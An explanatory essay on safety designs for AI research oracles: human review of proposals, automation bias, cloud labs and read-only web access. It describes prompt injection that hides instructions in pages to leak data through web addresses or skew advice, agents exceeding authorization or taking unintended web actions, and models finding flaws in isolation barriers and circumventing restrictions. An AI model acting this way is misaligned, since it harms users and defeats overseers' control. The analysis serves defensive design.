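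They expect R to be tiny because a complicated harm requires many mistaken safety judgments that fit together. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and real errors may have a common cause. If one false belief produced them all, the chance would be closer to 1%. They expect C to stay small because nothing in consequence-invariant training points toward the harmful pattern.

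Each part of LawZero's answer depends on further assumptions:

| Safeguard | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Consequence-invariant training | Developers never select versions by the effects of their advice, and nobody has slanted the data or starting assumptions toward a harmful result |
| Questions about hypothetical answers | The predictor judges the effects of its own answers accurately |
| Guardrail | The data are sufficient to recognize the danger, silence is safe, and many small accepted risks don't add up to a large one |
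| Safety bound | Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of error, and training doesn't make them much more common |

Nobody can calculate C or R directly for a real system. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar error, but failing to find them would not prove the claim. The theorem also excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

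The bound applies to harms that need many coordinated errors, such as an AI system's escape from human oversight. We can conclude little from it about the prosecutor's kind of steering, where a single biased test can change a company's decision about a drug. Consequence-invariant training is the relevant protection against such steering, because it gives the predictor no incentive to make its errors favor one decision.

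### Is an oracle already an agent if people follow its advice?

If people carry out everything an oracle recommends, its words have the same effects as an agent's actions. In the original proposal for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues accept that such an oracle may be viewed as an agent acting indirectly. By this argument, the oracle still controls the outcome even though people do the physical work.

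LawZero replies that influence alone doesn't make a system goal-directed. A weather forecast can keep a fishing fleet in port, but the forecasting program didn't predict a storm in order to keep the boats there. Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it favors one outcome over another when everything else is equal. Training determines whether a predictor does this, and people don't give it a goal by following its advice. If its probabilities depend only on the evidence, they will be the same however many people act on them, unless the question is about the effects of publishing the answer.

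The larger system can be an agent even if the predictor inside it isn't, as Bengio and colleagues say. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an arrangement in which separate software receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, while Scientist AI predicts the risks of those actions. The distinction still matters for safety because people can inspect a goal written into the surrounding software much more easily than one hidden in a neural network.

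This reply doesn't cover most of the systems now recommending experiments. Developers usually train language models partly on human approval, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a reward for an answer's effect on the person judging it. A company that records which recommendations its scientists liked, then trains the next version on those records, also rewards the system for proposals that please people.

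An honest predictor can also help one person steer another. If a company asks which trial would be most likely to persuade a regulator to approve its drug, the accurate answer may be a trial designed like the prosecutor's investigation. The regulator would then approve more useless drugs, even though the predictor had no stake in the approval.

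## Whether carrying out a proposal amounts to reviewing it

Carrying out a proposal amounts to reviewing it only under three conditions: the same person does the work, understands what it is for, and is free to refuse it. The main safety argument for keeping a human in the loop is that people who run an oracle's experiments could refuse any that look harmful or biased. But a person can be in the loop without meeting all three conditions. A surgeon who decides on a biopsy and then performs it meets them all. A technician who fills 384 wells from a list does the work but may not know what the mixtures are meant to show. The members of a biosafety committee can forbid an experiment that none of them will perform.

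### What review requires

To review a proposal, a person has to be able to recognize that it is harmful and then stop it. That takes five things:

- They know the purpose of the experiment, so they can tell whether a risky step is necessary.
- They can foresee its effects, including what happens if it goes wrong.
- They have time to think before anyone expects an answer.
- They have the authority to stop it.
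- Refusing costs them nothing, whether in pay, extra paperwork or standing with colleagues.

Laws that require human oversight often require less than a real review. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict only decisions that a machine makes alone, so a person who approves every decision without checking it may satisfy them. Another 14 emphasize the human's discretion, and seven require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Those seven suggest that reviewers need the authority to disagree, an understanding of the algorithm, and a habit of weighing all relevant information.

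Green argues that even these conditions seldom improve decisions. American judges can override risk scores, but they have often done so to detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. In some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Green also warns that oversight rules shift blame. After a false facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although his department had chosen the system.

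Most of Green's examples come from courts, policing and welfare, where people often predict worse than the algorithm they are supposed to check. The case against human review is weaker in a laboratory, because a technician may know things that an oracle doesn't, such as which reagent has gone bad. But knowing about reagents doesn't help much if the danger lies in the purpose of the experiment.

### The arithmetic of rare harms

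Suppose an oracle makes 10,000 proposals, of which 20 are harmful. A reviewer catches 60% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The reviewer then stops 12 harmful proposals, misses eight and wrongly flags about 200 harmless ones (2% of 9,980), so only about one in 18 flagged proposals is harmful.

Reviewing 10,000 proposals at 50 a day takes 200 working days. The reviewer objects about once a day, and nearly every objection wastes colleagues' time over a harmless experiment. About once every 17 days, an objection is correct, and its only result is that nothing bad happens. So everyone often sees objections waste time and rarely sees them help. Someone who approved every proposal without reading it would be right 99.8% of the time.

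If a second reviewer with the same error rates also checked each proposal, about three harmful proposals would get through instead of eight, but false alarms would roughly double. This estimate also assumes that the two reviewers make independent mistakes. If both read the same persuasive explanation from the oracle, they may miss the same proposals.

Showing people fewer proposals helps more. Suppose a filter picks out 500 that include 18 of the 20 harmful ones. A reviewer with the same error rates then stops about 11 of the 18 and raises about ten false alarms, so more than half the objections are correct. The reviewer stops almost as many harmful proposals as without the filter while reading a twentieth as many proposals, and could spend the time saved on reading each one more carefully.

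### How often people approve what a coding agent asks

The largest body of data on human approval comes from coding agents, which ask permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone don't show that users were careless, since even a perfect reviewer in the example above would approve 99.8%.

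Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of harmful proposals would stop about three of the 20 in the example, and one who caught 5% would stop one.

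The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care about damage, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. In the March evaluation, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized.

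Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. People may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, but a plan also shows them the purpose of the work, and they are asked to review plans less often. This suggests that scientists should review an oracle's research plan instead of approving each experiment separately.

People who check an agent's results carefully don't necessarily check its actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. A scientist might likewise analyze an oracle's results carefully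 after barely reading the procedure that produced them.

Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected the exact changes to their files were more careful about several kinds of risky action, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

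Fatigue can't explain every bad approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised a simulated day of only 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Some participants decided on every action themselves, some saw only the requests that a model forwarded to them, and some wrote rules in advance. The written rules blocked the least overreach. The model forwarded all seven overreaching actions, but according to a summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a person explicitly approved most of the overreach in the experiment.

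Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely participants examined a request depended on their trust in the agent, the task's importance, time pressure and the possible consequences. An oracle that has given good advice for months will therefore tend to get less scrutiny, even if its next proposal is unlike any before it.

### Automation bias

People can read a proposal attentively and still approve it because a machine suggested it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them.

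In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 participants check an AI's readings of carbon dioxide emissions from tables in company reports. The researchers staged the AI's suggestions so that they could control the errors. Participants who had to correct any figure they flagged as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, but people who were skeptical of AI caught more errors. A laboratory that makes technicians write a report whenever they refuse an experiment should therefore expect fewer refusals, including fewer justified ones.

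A convincing rationale can also mislead experts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. But in 48 cases, the physician had been right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, but the difference is large, and it matters here because an oracle would normally give reasons for its proposals.

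In *Stuck on Suggestions (2026)*, medical experts made 560 assessments of the share of tumor cells in tissue with AI advice. They dropped a correct judgment for a wrong one in 38 of them, or 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. Measured the same way, the rate in the skin-disease study was only 3%, although physicians there abandoned a correct answer in about a third of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong.

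*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. Studies of experts doing their usual work found much weaker evidence of it or none. Scientists running proposed experiments may therefore review better than the testers and online workers did, at least when the proposals are in their own field.

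### Detectors that worked before anyone understood them

People can sometimes check that a proposal works without understanding it. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a program called Urania to design instruments that detect gravitational waves, which are ripples in spacetime. Existing detectors such as LIGO split a laser beam between two long arms and compare the light that returns.

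Urania began with a grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters that had hundreds of adjustable settings. It changed the settings to improve the detector's simulated sensitivity and removed parts that made no difference. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, the researchers had 50 designs that beat a planned LIGO upgrade in simulation, even after they had tuned the upgrade for the same task. The leading designs were 2.2 to 5.3 times as sensitive as the upgrade at their best frequencies.

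The researchers could calculate a design's performance long before they could explain it. Rana Adhikari says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that he would have called one design ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. The researchers took months to work out that it sent light around an extra three-kilometer ring, probably using a theoretical idea Russian physicists had published decades earlier. The published paper explains three of the designs in detail, but many of Urania's techniques are still "completely alien" to the researchers, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*.

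The simulation was a useful check only on what it measured. It calculated sensitivity at 100 frequencies. With fewer, Urania produced useless designs whose sensitivity peaked at exactly the tested frequencies. Later, Krenn and colleagues found that some simplified designs had far too much noise from heat, which the main search had left out. They raised the minimum distance between parts from 10 centimeters to 5 meters and optimized the designs again. They could find the heat problem without understanding a design, but they had to know that heat matters in a detector.

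Small errors in building a detector could also spoil it. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors (2025)* shows that changing one setting can alter a simulated detector's quality by several orders of magnitude. Physicists can examine such effects in the simulation too, before buying the mirrors.

Another of Krenn's programs proposed a new way to entangle particles of light. Krenn was sure it was wrong, but a separate mathematical analysis showed that it should work. A team in China then built the experiment, and it worked. The proposal passed two checks before it was accepted, and failing either would have wasted only time and money.

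### When the harm lies in running the experiment

Checking results can replace understanding when the check is safe, covers everything that matters and comes before people commit to the proposal. Detector designs nearly meet these conditions because physicists have a reliable simulator. Krenn and colleagues list such a simulator, along with a clear objective, among the requirements for using their method elsewhere. A new cloning procedure meets all three conditions because people can try it on harmless bacteria and count the colonies.

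A test can't protect people from harm that the test itself causes. If researchers test whether a change makes a virus spread more easily, a positive result means the more dangerous virus already exists. An untried reaction may release a poisonous gas the first time someone runs it, and a drug may injure the first patient. In these cases, someone has to foresee the danger from the proposal alone, and a reviewer who doesn't understand the proposal can't do that.

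Results are also no help if the oracle has steered people through its choice of tests, because every result may be true.

### What human work protects even without understanding

Having people run the experiments can limit harm even when nobody reviews the proposals well, because people work slowly. That slowness counted against the oracle in earlier comparisons. Suppose people take two days to notice that a series of experiments is producing something toxic. At ten experiments a day, they will have run 20 by then, while an automated facility running 50 an hour would have run 2,400.

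A physical experiment usually needs several people, any of whom may ask questions. If four people each have an independent 20% chance of recognizing a harmful experiment, the chance that at least one does is 59%. But someone who only orders chemicals or labels tubes sees less of the experiment's purpose, so splitting up the work can lower each person's chance of recognizing harm. The work also leaves purchase orders, stored samples and waste, which investigators can examine later. By contrast, only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions.

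Institutions add checks outside the laboratory. Ethics boards examine research on people, biosafety committees examine work with dangerous organisms, and many suppliers of synthetic DNA compare orders with known dangerous sequences. The boards and committees meet several of the conditions for real review, because they ask about the purpose, have time to consult experts, and can refuse without losing results they were hoping for. They also usually judge a whole protocol, which avoids much of the fatigue of reviewing thousands of separate requests. Green's remedy is similar, in that an agency must publicly justify an algorithm before using it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works.

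These reviews were designed for human researchers, who propose experiments slowly. An oracle that revised its protocol every day would either overload a committee or tempt people to treat each revision as too minor to report.

### Which protections survive in a cloud laboratory

A cloud laboratory uses machines to run experiments for customers who may never visit it. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes these laboratories as fully automated and says they make export controls harder to apply. Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) opened one that gives customers access to more than 70 instruments through a web browser.

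Companies have long paid contract laboratories to do experiments, but customers could give only general directions, such as which molecule to make. The contractor's chemists had to understand the request well enough to work out a procedure. Customers of cloud laboratories can specify every low-level step, as a chief executive explained in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019). A machine that receives a complete procedure can run it without anyone at the facility understanding the request.

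| Protection | When people do the work | In a cloud laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Slowness | Hands and working hours limit the pace | Mostly lost, though queues and incubation times remain |
| Cooperation | Several people see parts of the experiment | Weaker, since fewer people handle the samples |
| Records | Orders, notebooks and waste, often with gaps | Potentially better, if the provider keeps every instruction and someone reads the logs |
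| Ethics and biosafety committees | The researcher's institution can insist on approval | Depends on the customer's institution or the provider's rules |
| Supplier screening | Applies to ordered DNA | Still applies to ordered DNA, but not necessarily to DNA made on site |

The Biologist's *What are Cloud Labs?* reports that biosecurity experts worry about people using cloud labs to avoid the oversight of an institutional laboratory. The forum post *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* argues that there are far fewer cloud labs than some warnings suggest, and that exaggerating the risk could alienate allies. Having few providers would make it easier to require the same checks at all of them.

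For example, a provider could refuse a customer's first order until a biosafety committee had approved the protocol. Software could then compare each later order with the approved version and send only those that differ to a person. The reviewer's workload would be closer to the 500 filtered proposals than the original 10,000, provided the software could detect dangerous departures from the protocol.

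## Letting the system read freely while people approve its actions

A filter that sends only some requests to a person needs a rule for choosing them. One simple rule lets the system look things up freely but requires a person's approval for anything that would change the world outside it, such as purchases, messages, code changes and physical experiments. The system then has read-only access, so it works as an agent when it looks things up and as an oracle, which can only make recommendations, for everything else.

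### What free reading saves

The time this saves depends on the kind of query. The table compares four inquiries, assuming that queries run one after another and a person is always available. In the middle design, the system runs searches and simulations itself, and each physical trial waits an hour for approval before a machine runs it. With a closed oracle, a person spends one minute relaying each search, ten minutes on each simulation, and four hours setting up and reporting each physical trial by hand.

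| Inquiry | Full agent | Free reading, approved actions | Closed oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 web searches of 2 seconds | 3 min 20 s | 3 min 20 s | 1 h 43 min |
| 40 simulations of 5 minutes | 3 h 20 min | 3 h 20 min | 10 h |
| 5 incubations of 20 hours | 100 h | 105 h | 120 h |
| 100 physical trials of 10 minutes | 17 h | 117 h | 417 h |

A system that can read freely keeps an agent's full advantage in web research, where long chains of searches matter most. It also keeps the advantage in data analysis and simulation, which happen on a computer. In the catalyst search that Kavalsky and colleagues studied, a system allowed to submit its own calculations would have kept the 1.6-fold gain from not waiting for a person. People would still have to limit its computing time, which costs money and may delay other users' work.

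The middle design loses most on fast physical trials. An hour's wait for approval makes a ten-minute trial take seven times as long. If a person approves the whole series at the start, within stated limits on ingredients and quantities, the 100 trials take about 18 hours instead of 117. But the person is then approving trials the system hasn't chosen yet, so the limits have to exclude anything dangerous.

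### Levels of permission

Several steps lie between a closed oracle and full autonomy. In the first four rows of the table, people approve every action. Each row keeps the exposures of the rows above it and adds its own.

| Level | What the system may do alone | Rounds and delay | What it newly exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed oracle | Compute on data that people supply | A wait in every round, including every round of searches | People, to misleading answers and proposals |
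| Stored web | Search and read a saved copy | No wait for saved pages, but a wait for missing or newer ones | The system, to false or hostile text in the copy |
| Search service | Send short queries and read the results | No wait, but some databases stay out of reach | The wording of each query, to the search provider |
| Live reading | Fetch any public page | No wait for reading, and one wait per round of actions | Websites that change when someone opens a page, and any data in the system's requests |
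| Approved plan | Act within limits that a person has set | One wait per plan | Whatever the limits fail to exclude |
| Full autonomy | Choose and carry out any action | No waits | Everything the system can reach |

A laboratory can mix these levels. It might let the system read live sources freely and approve dye-mixing trials a hundred at a time, but still have someone check every order for chemicals.

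### "Safe" requests on the web

Read-only access works as intended only if reading changes nothing, and the web has a rule to this effect. Every request a browser sends to a website includes a method, a word that indicates the request's purpose. GET is for retrieving a page, POST is for submitting data for the site to process, and DELETE is for removing something from the site. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current standard, also called RFC 9110, describes GET as the web's primary way of retrieving information. It classes GET as a "safe" method, meaning that it is essentially read-only and that the sender neither requests nor expects any change on the server.

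"Safe" therefore describes what a request is meant to do, and the site's designer decides what it actually does. Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods* reproduces part of an earlier version of the standard, which presents it as an established convention that GET should only retrieve data. Gourley, Totty and colleagues (2002), in *HTTP*, explain that safe methods aren't guaranteed to cause no action, so web developers have to make sure they don't. *CWE-650*, an entry in a catalog of software weaknesses, describes sites that block POST, PUT and DELETE and then assume that nobody can alter their data, although the protocol doesn't prevent a GET request from altering it.

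Suppose a clinic's website lists a patient's appointments, each with a "cancel" link that works through GET. A person would read the word and leave the link alone, but a program that opens every link to see what is there would cancel all the appointments, even though each of its requests was formally safe. This can happen only if the program is logged in to the patient's account. A system without accounts or passwords would avoid most accidents of this kind, but it couldn't read subscription journals or the clinic's own records.

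A harmless search can also look like an action, because many sites send searches by POST, the method they also use for orders and complaints. A filter that allows only GET blocks these searches, but allowing POST would let the orders through too. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the HTTP standard, proposes a new method for searches. A QUERY request puts the search terms in its body, as a POST request does, but the method is explicitly defined as safe. Filters could then recognize more searches if websites adopted QUERY and used it only for safe requests.

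### What reading gives away and lets in

Even a read-only request reveals what the system is looking for. If a drug company's system searches for an unpublished compound together with "liver damage", the search provider can infer that the company is working on the compound and that it may harm the liver.

Requests can also carry data out. A web address of 1,000 characters, each chosen from 64 symbols, holds 6,000 bits, or 750 bytes, which is enough for a paragraph of confidential text. A low-bandwidth oracle's choice from 16 answers conveys only four bits. Restricting the system to a fixed list of pages reduces the flow but doesn't stop it, because choosing one page out of 1,024 conveys ten bits to anyone who can see which page the system opened.

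Web pages can also contain instructions aimed at AI systems, an attack called prompt injection. A language model receives its user's request and the page's text as one stream of words, so it may follow a sentence on the page as if the user had written it. The user may never see that sentence, because the page's author can hide it from human readers.

Requiring approval for actions limits the damage a web page can do. If a page instructs the system to buy something, the system can only propose the purchase. But the page could also instruct the system to copy confidential data into the next address it opens, and no one reviews that request because it counts as reading. A page could also distort the system's advice. If the system accepts a supplier's claim that only one brand of reagent works, it sends a scientist a purchase request with a plausible reason, and even experts often accept such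 requests.

A system can leak data through a web address only if it holds confidential data, reads text from outsiders and can send requests that outsiders see. Developers can prevent the leak by removing any one of these conditions. For example, one system could read the web and summarize the published literature, and a second system without web access could combine that summary with the company's own results.

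### Where developers draw the line

Some products, such as Google's Deep Research agent, do almost nothing except read. Reading and acting are harder to separate in coding agents because the same command line can list files or delete them. In Anthropic's Claude Code, an automated classifier now decides many permission requests by default.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes using isolated environments or classifiers for its staff's most autonomous uses of agents, and automated review of changes to infrastructure code before they merge. This follows the distinction between reading and acting, but software rather than people does much of the approving.

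Anthropic has stricter rules for tests of hacking ability, in which models run with fewer safeguards. By default, the model has no internet access, and the test environment can connect only to the service that runs the model. The prompt must state which targets, actions and connections are allowed. Anthropic also wants these limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access, because an instruction still applies if someone has set up the environment wrongly and made the claim false.

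Physical equipment needs a similar division between reading and acting. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for agents that operate devices, is open in preview to research laboratories and manufacturers. Taking a temperature reading is usually harmless, but turning on a heater may not be, so a laboratory could let an agent take readings freely and require approval before it turns on a heater.

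OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* calls for different precautions at each stage of development: isolated environments during research, close monitoring once staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, having found that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

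In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted their models' access to the live web. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, with minimal real-world impact. Anthropic withdrew live internet access from all its internal evaluations on October 9, according to Constantin's *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI withdrew it from all training of its most advanced models, which now search a stored copy of the web. The UK AI Security Institute also no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

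### Reading without the live web

Moving to a stored copy was a large step. The Czech news report *OpenAI přešla na trénink bez internetu* (Kurfürst, 2026) cites TechCrunch's account that people at AI laboratories had recently considered it almost unworkable to cut development off from the internet.

A stored copy removes several dangers. Outsiders never see what the system searches for, and filling in a form on a saved page doesn't send anyone an order or complaint. The copy may still contain hostile text, but staff can screen pages before the system reads them.

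The copy will lack some pages and hold outdated versions of others. Suppose it contains 95% of the pages that an inquiry might need, and the gaps fall at random. A chain of four pages is then complete 81% of the time, and a chain of ten only 60%. At 99% coverage, the figures are 96% and 90%. Gaps therefore do the most harm to long chains of searches, which are the main reason to let a system read freely. If 1% of the relevant pages change each week, about 10% will have changed after ten weeks, and the system may have no way to identify them. Outdated pages matter little for the boiling point of a solvent but a great deal for a supplier's stock or a list of clinical trials that are still recruiting.

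People can fill these gaps. At 95% coverage, someone has to fetch one missing page for every two ten-page inquiries. If fetching a page takes a minute, the average delay is 30 seconds per inquiry, compared with ten minutes if a person relayed every page. The same person could also check for newer versions of the few pages the answer depends on.

The system must also be unable to reach anything beyond the stored copy. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI can't yet achieve complete isolation, because some monitoring and testing need outside connections. When OpenAI told its strongest models to try to bypass the new barriers, they found real flaws. Constantin adds that the models found no easy way out that OpenAI's monitors would miss, but the company expects future models to discover weaknesses it doesn't know about.

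A narrow search interface gives the system fresher information, as recent as the search service's index. The system sends the service a few words and receives text in return. It can't open addresses of its own choosing, fill in forms, or use databases that need several clicks or a login. The provider still sees every query, but a limit of 100 characters drawn from 64 symbols would cap each one at 600 bits, a tenth of what the long web address could carry. An attacker who hid instructions in a page would also need access to the provider's records to read what the system sent.

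Simulators can replace the web for some purposes. In tests that Anthropic describes, a second language model invented the result of every tool call, so the tested model's actions couldn't affect a real website. Developers can use such a simulator to see how a system behaves or to let it practice choosing searches. But the simulator can't supply a fact that neither the second model nor its instructions contain, so a system can't use it to find out whether a journal published a new result last week. A physical simulator is more informative when people know the governing equations, as in the design of gravitational-wave detectors, and less so for living cells.

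### Is the line clear enough?

The best argument for separating reading from acting is that most serious actions require something that people can withhold. Buying requires a means of payment, sending an email requires an account, changing a shared program requires permission to merge, and running an experiment requires equipment. A laboratory that keeps these from the system doesn't have to judge the intention behind each request. In a project with 500 searches and ten actions, reviewers also see ten requests instead of 510, which reduces approval fatigue. Search engines have long fetched web pages automatically on an enormous scale, so well-run sites already expect programs to open their links.

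The argument against this boundary is that it is only as reliable as the websites the system visits. Some links trigger actions when a program opens them, and many forms accept submissions without payment or an account, so withholding passwords would not stop the system from filing a false report on a public form. A capable model that persists in trying to finish its task may also try to get around a restriction. Anthropic attributes part of the risk in cyber evaluations to this behavior, because those evaluations reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles and may run thousands of times.

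The number of requests matters as much as the danger of each one. Suppose one live request in a million has a harmful side effect. A scientist whose system makes 100 requests a day would cause one about every 27 years, on average. A developer whose training runs make ten million requests a day would cause about ten a day. So AI companies can have good reason to withdraw live access from training and testing, even if live access poses little risk for a scientist with an ordinary research assistant.

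The same estimate wouldn't apply to a system that reads hostile pages while it has access to a company's secrets, because an attacker can choose the target and keep trying. In that case, the company would do better to use a stored copy or a narrow search service, and have people fetch what is missing. If the system has no live connection and no means of payment, a deceptive page can still corrupt its advice but can't make it place an order.
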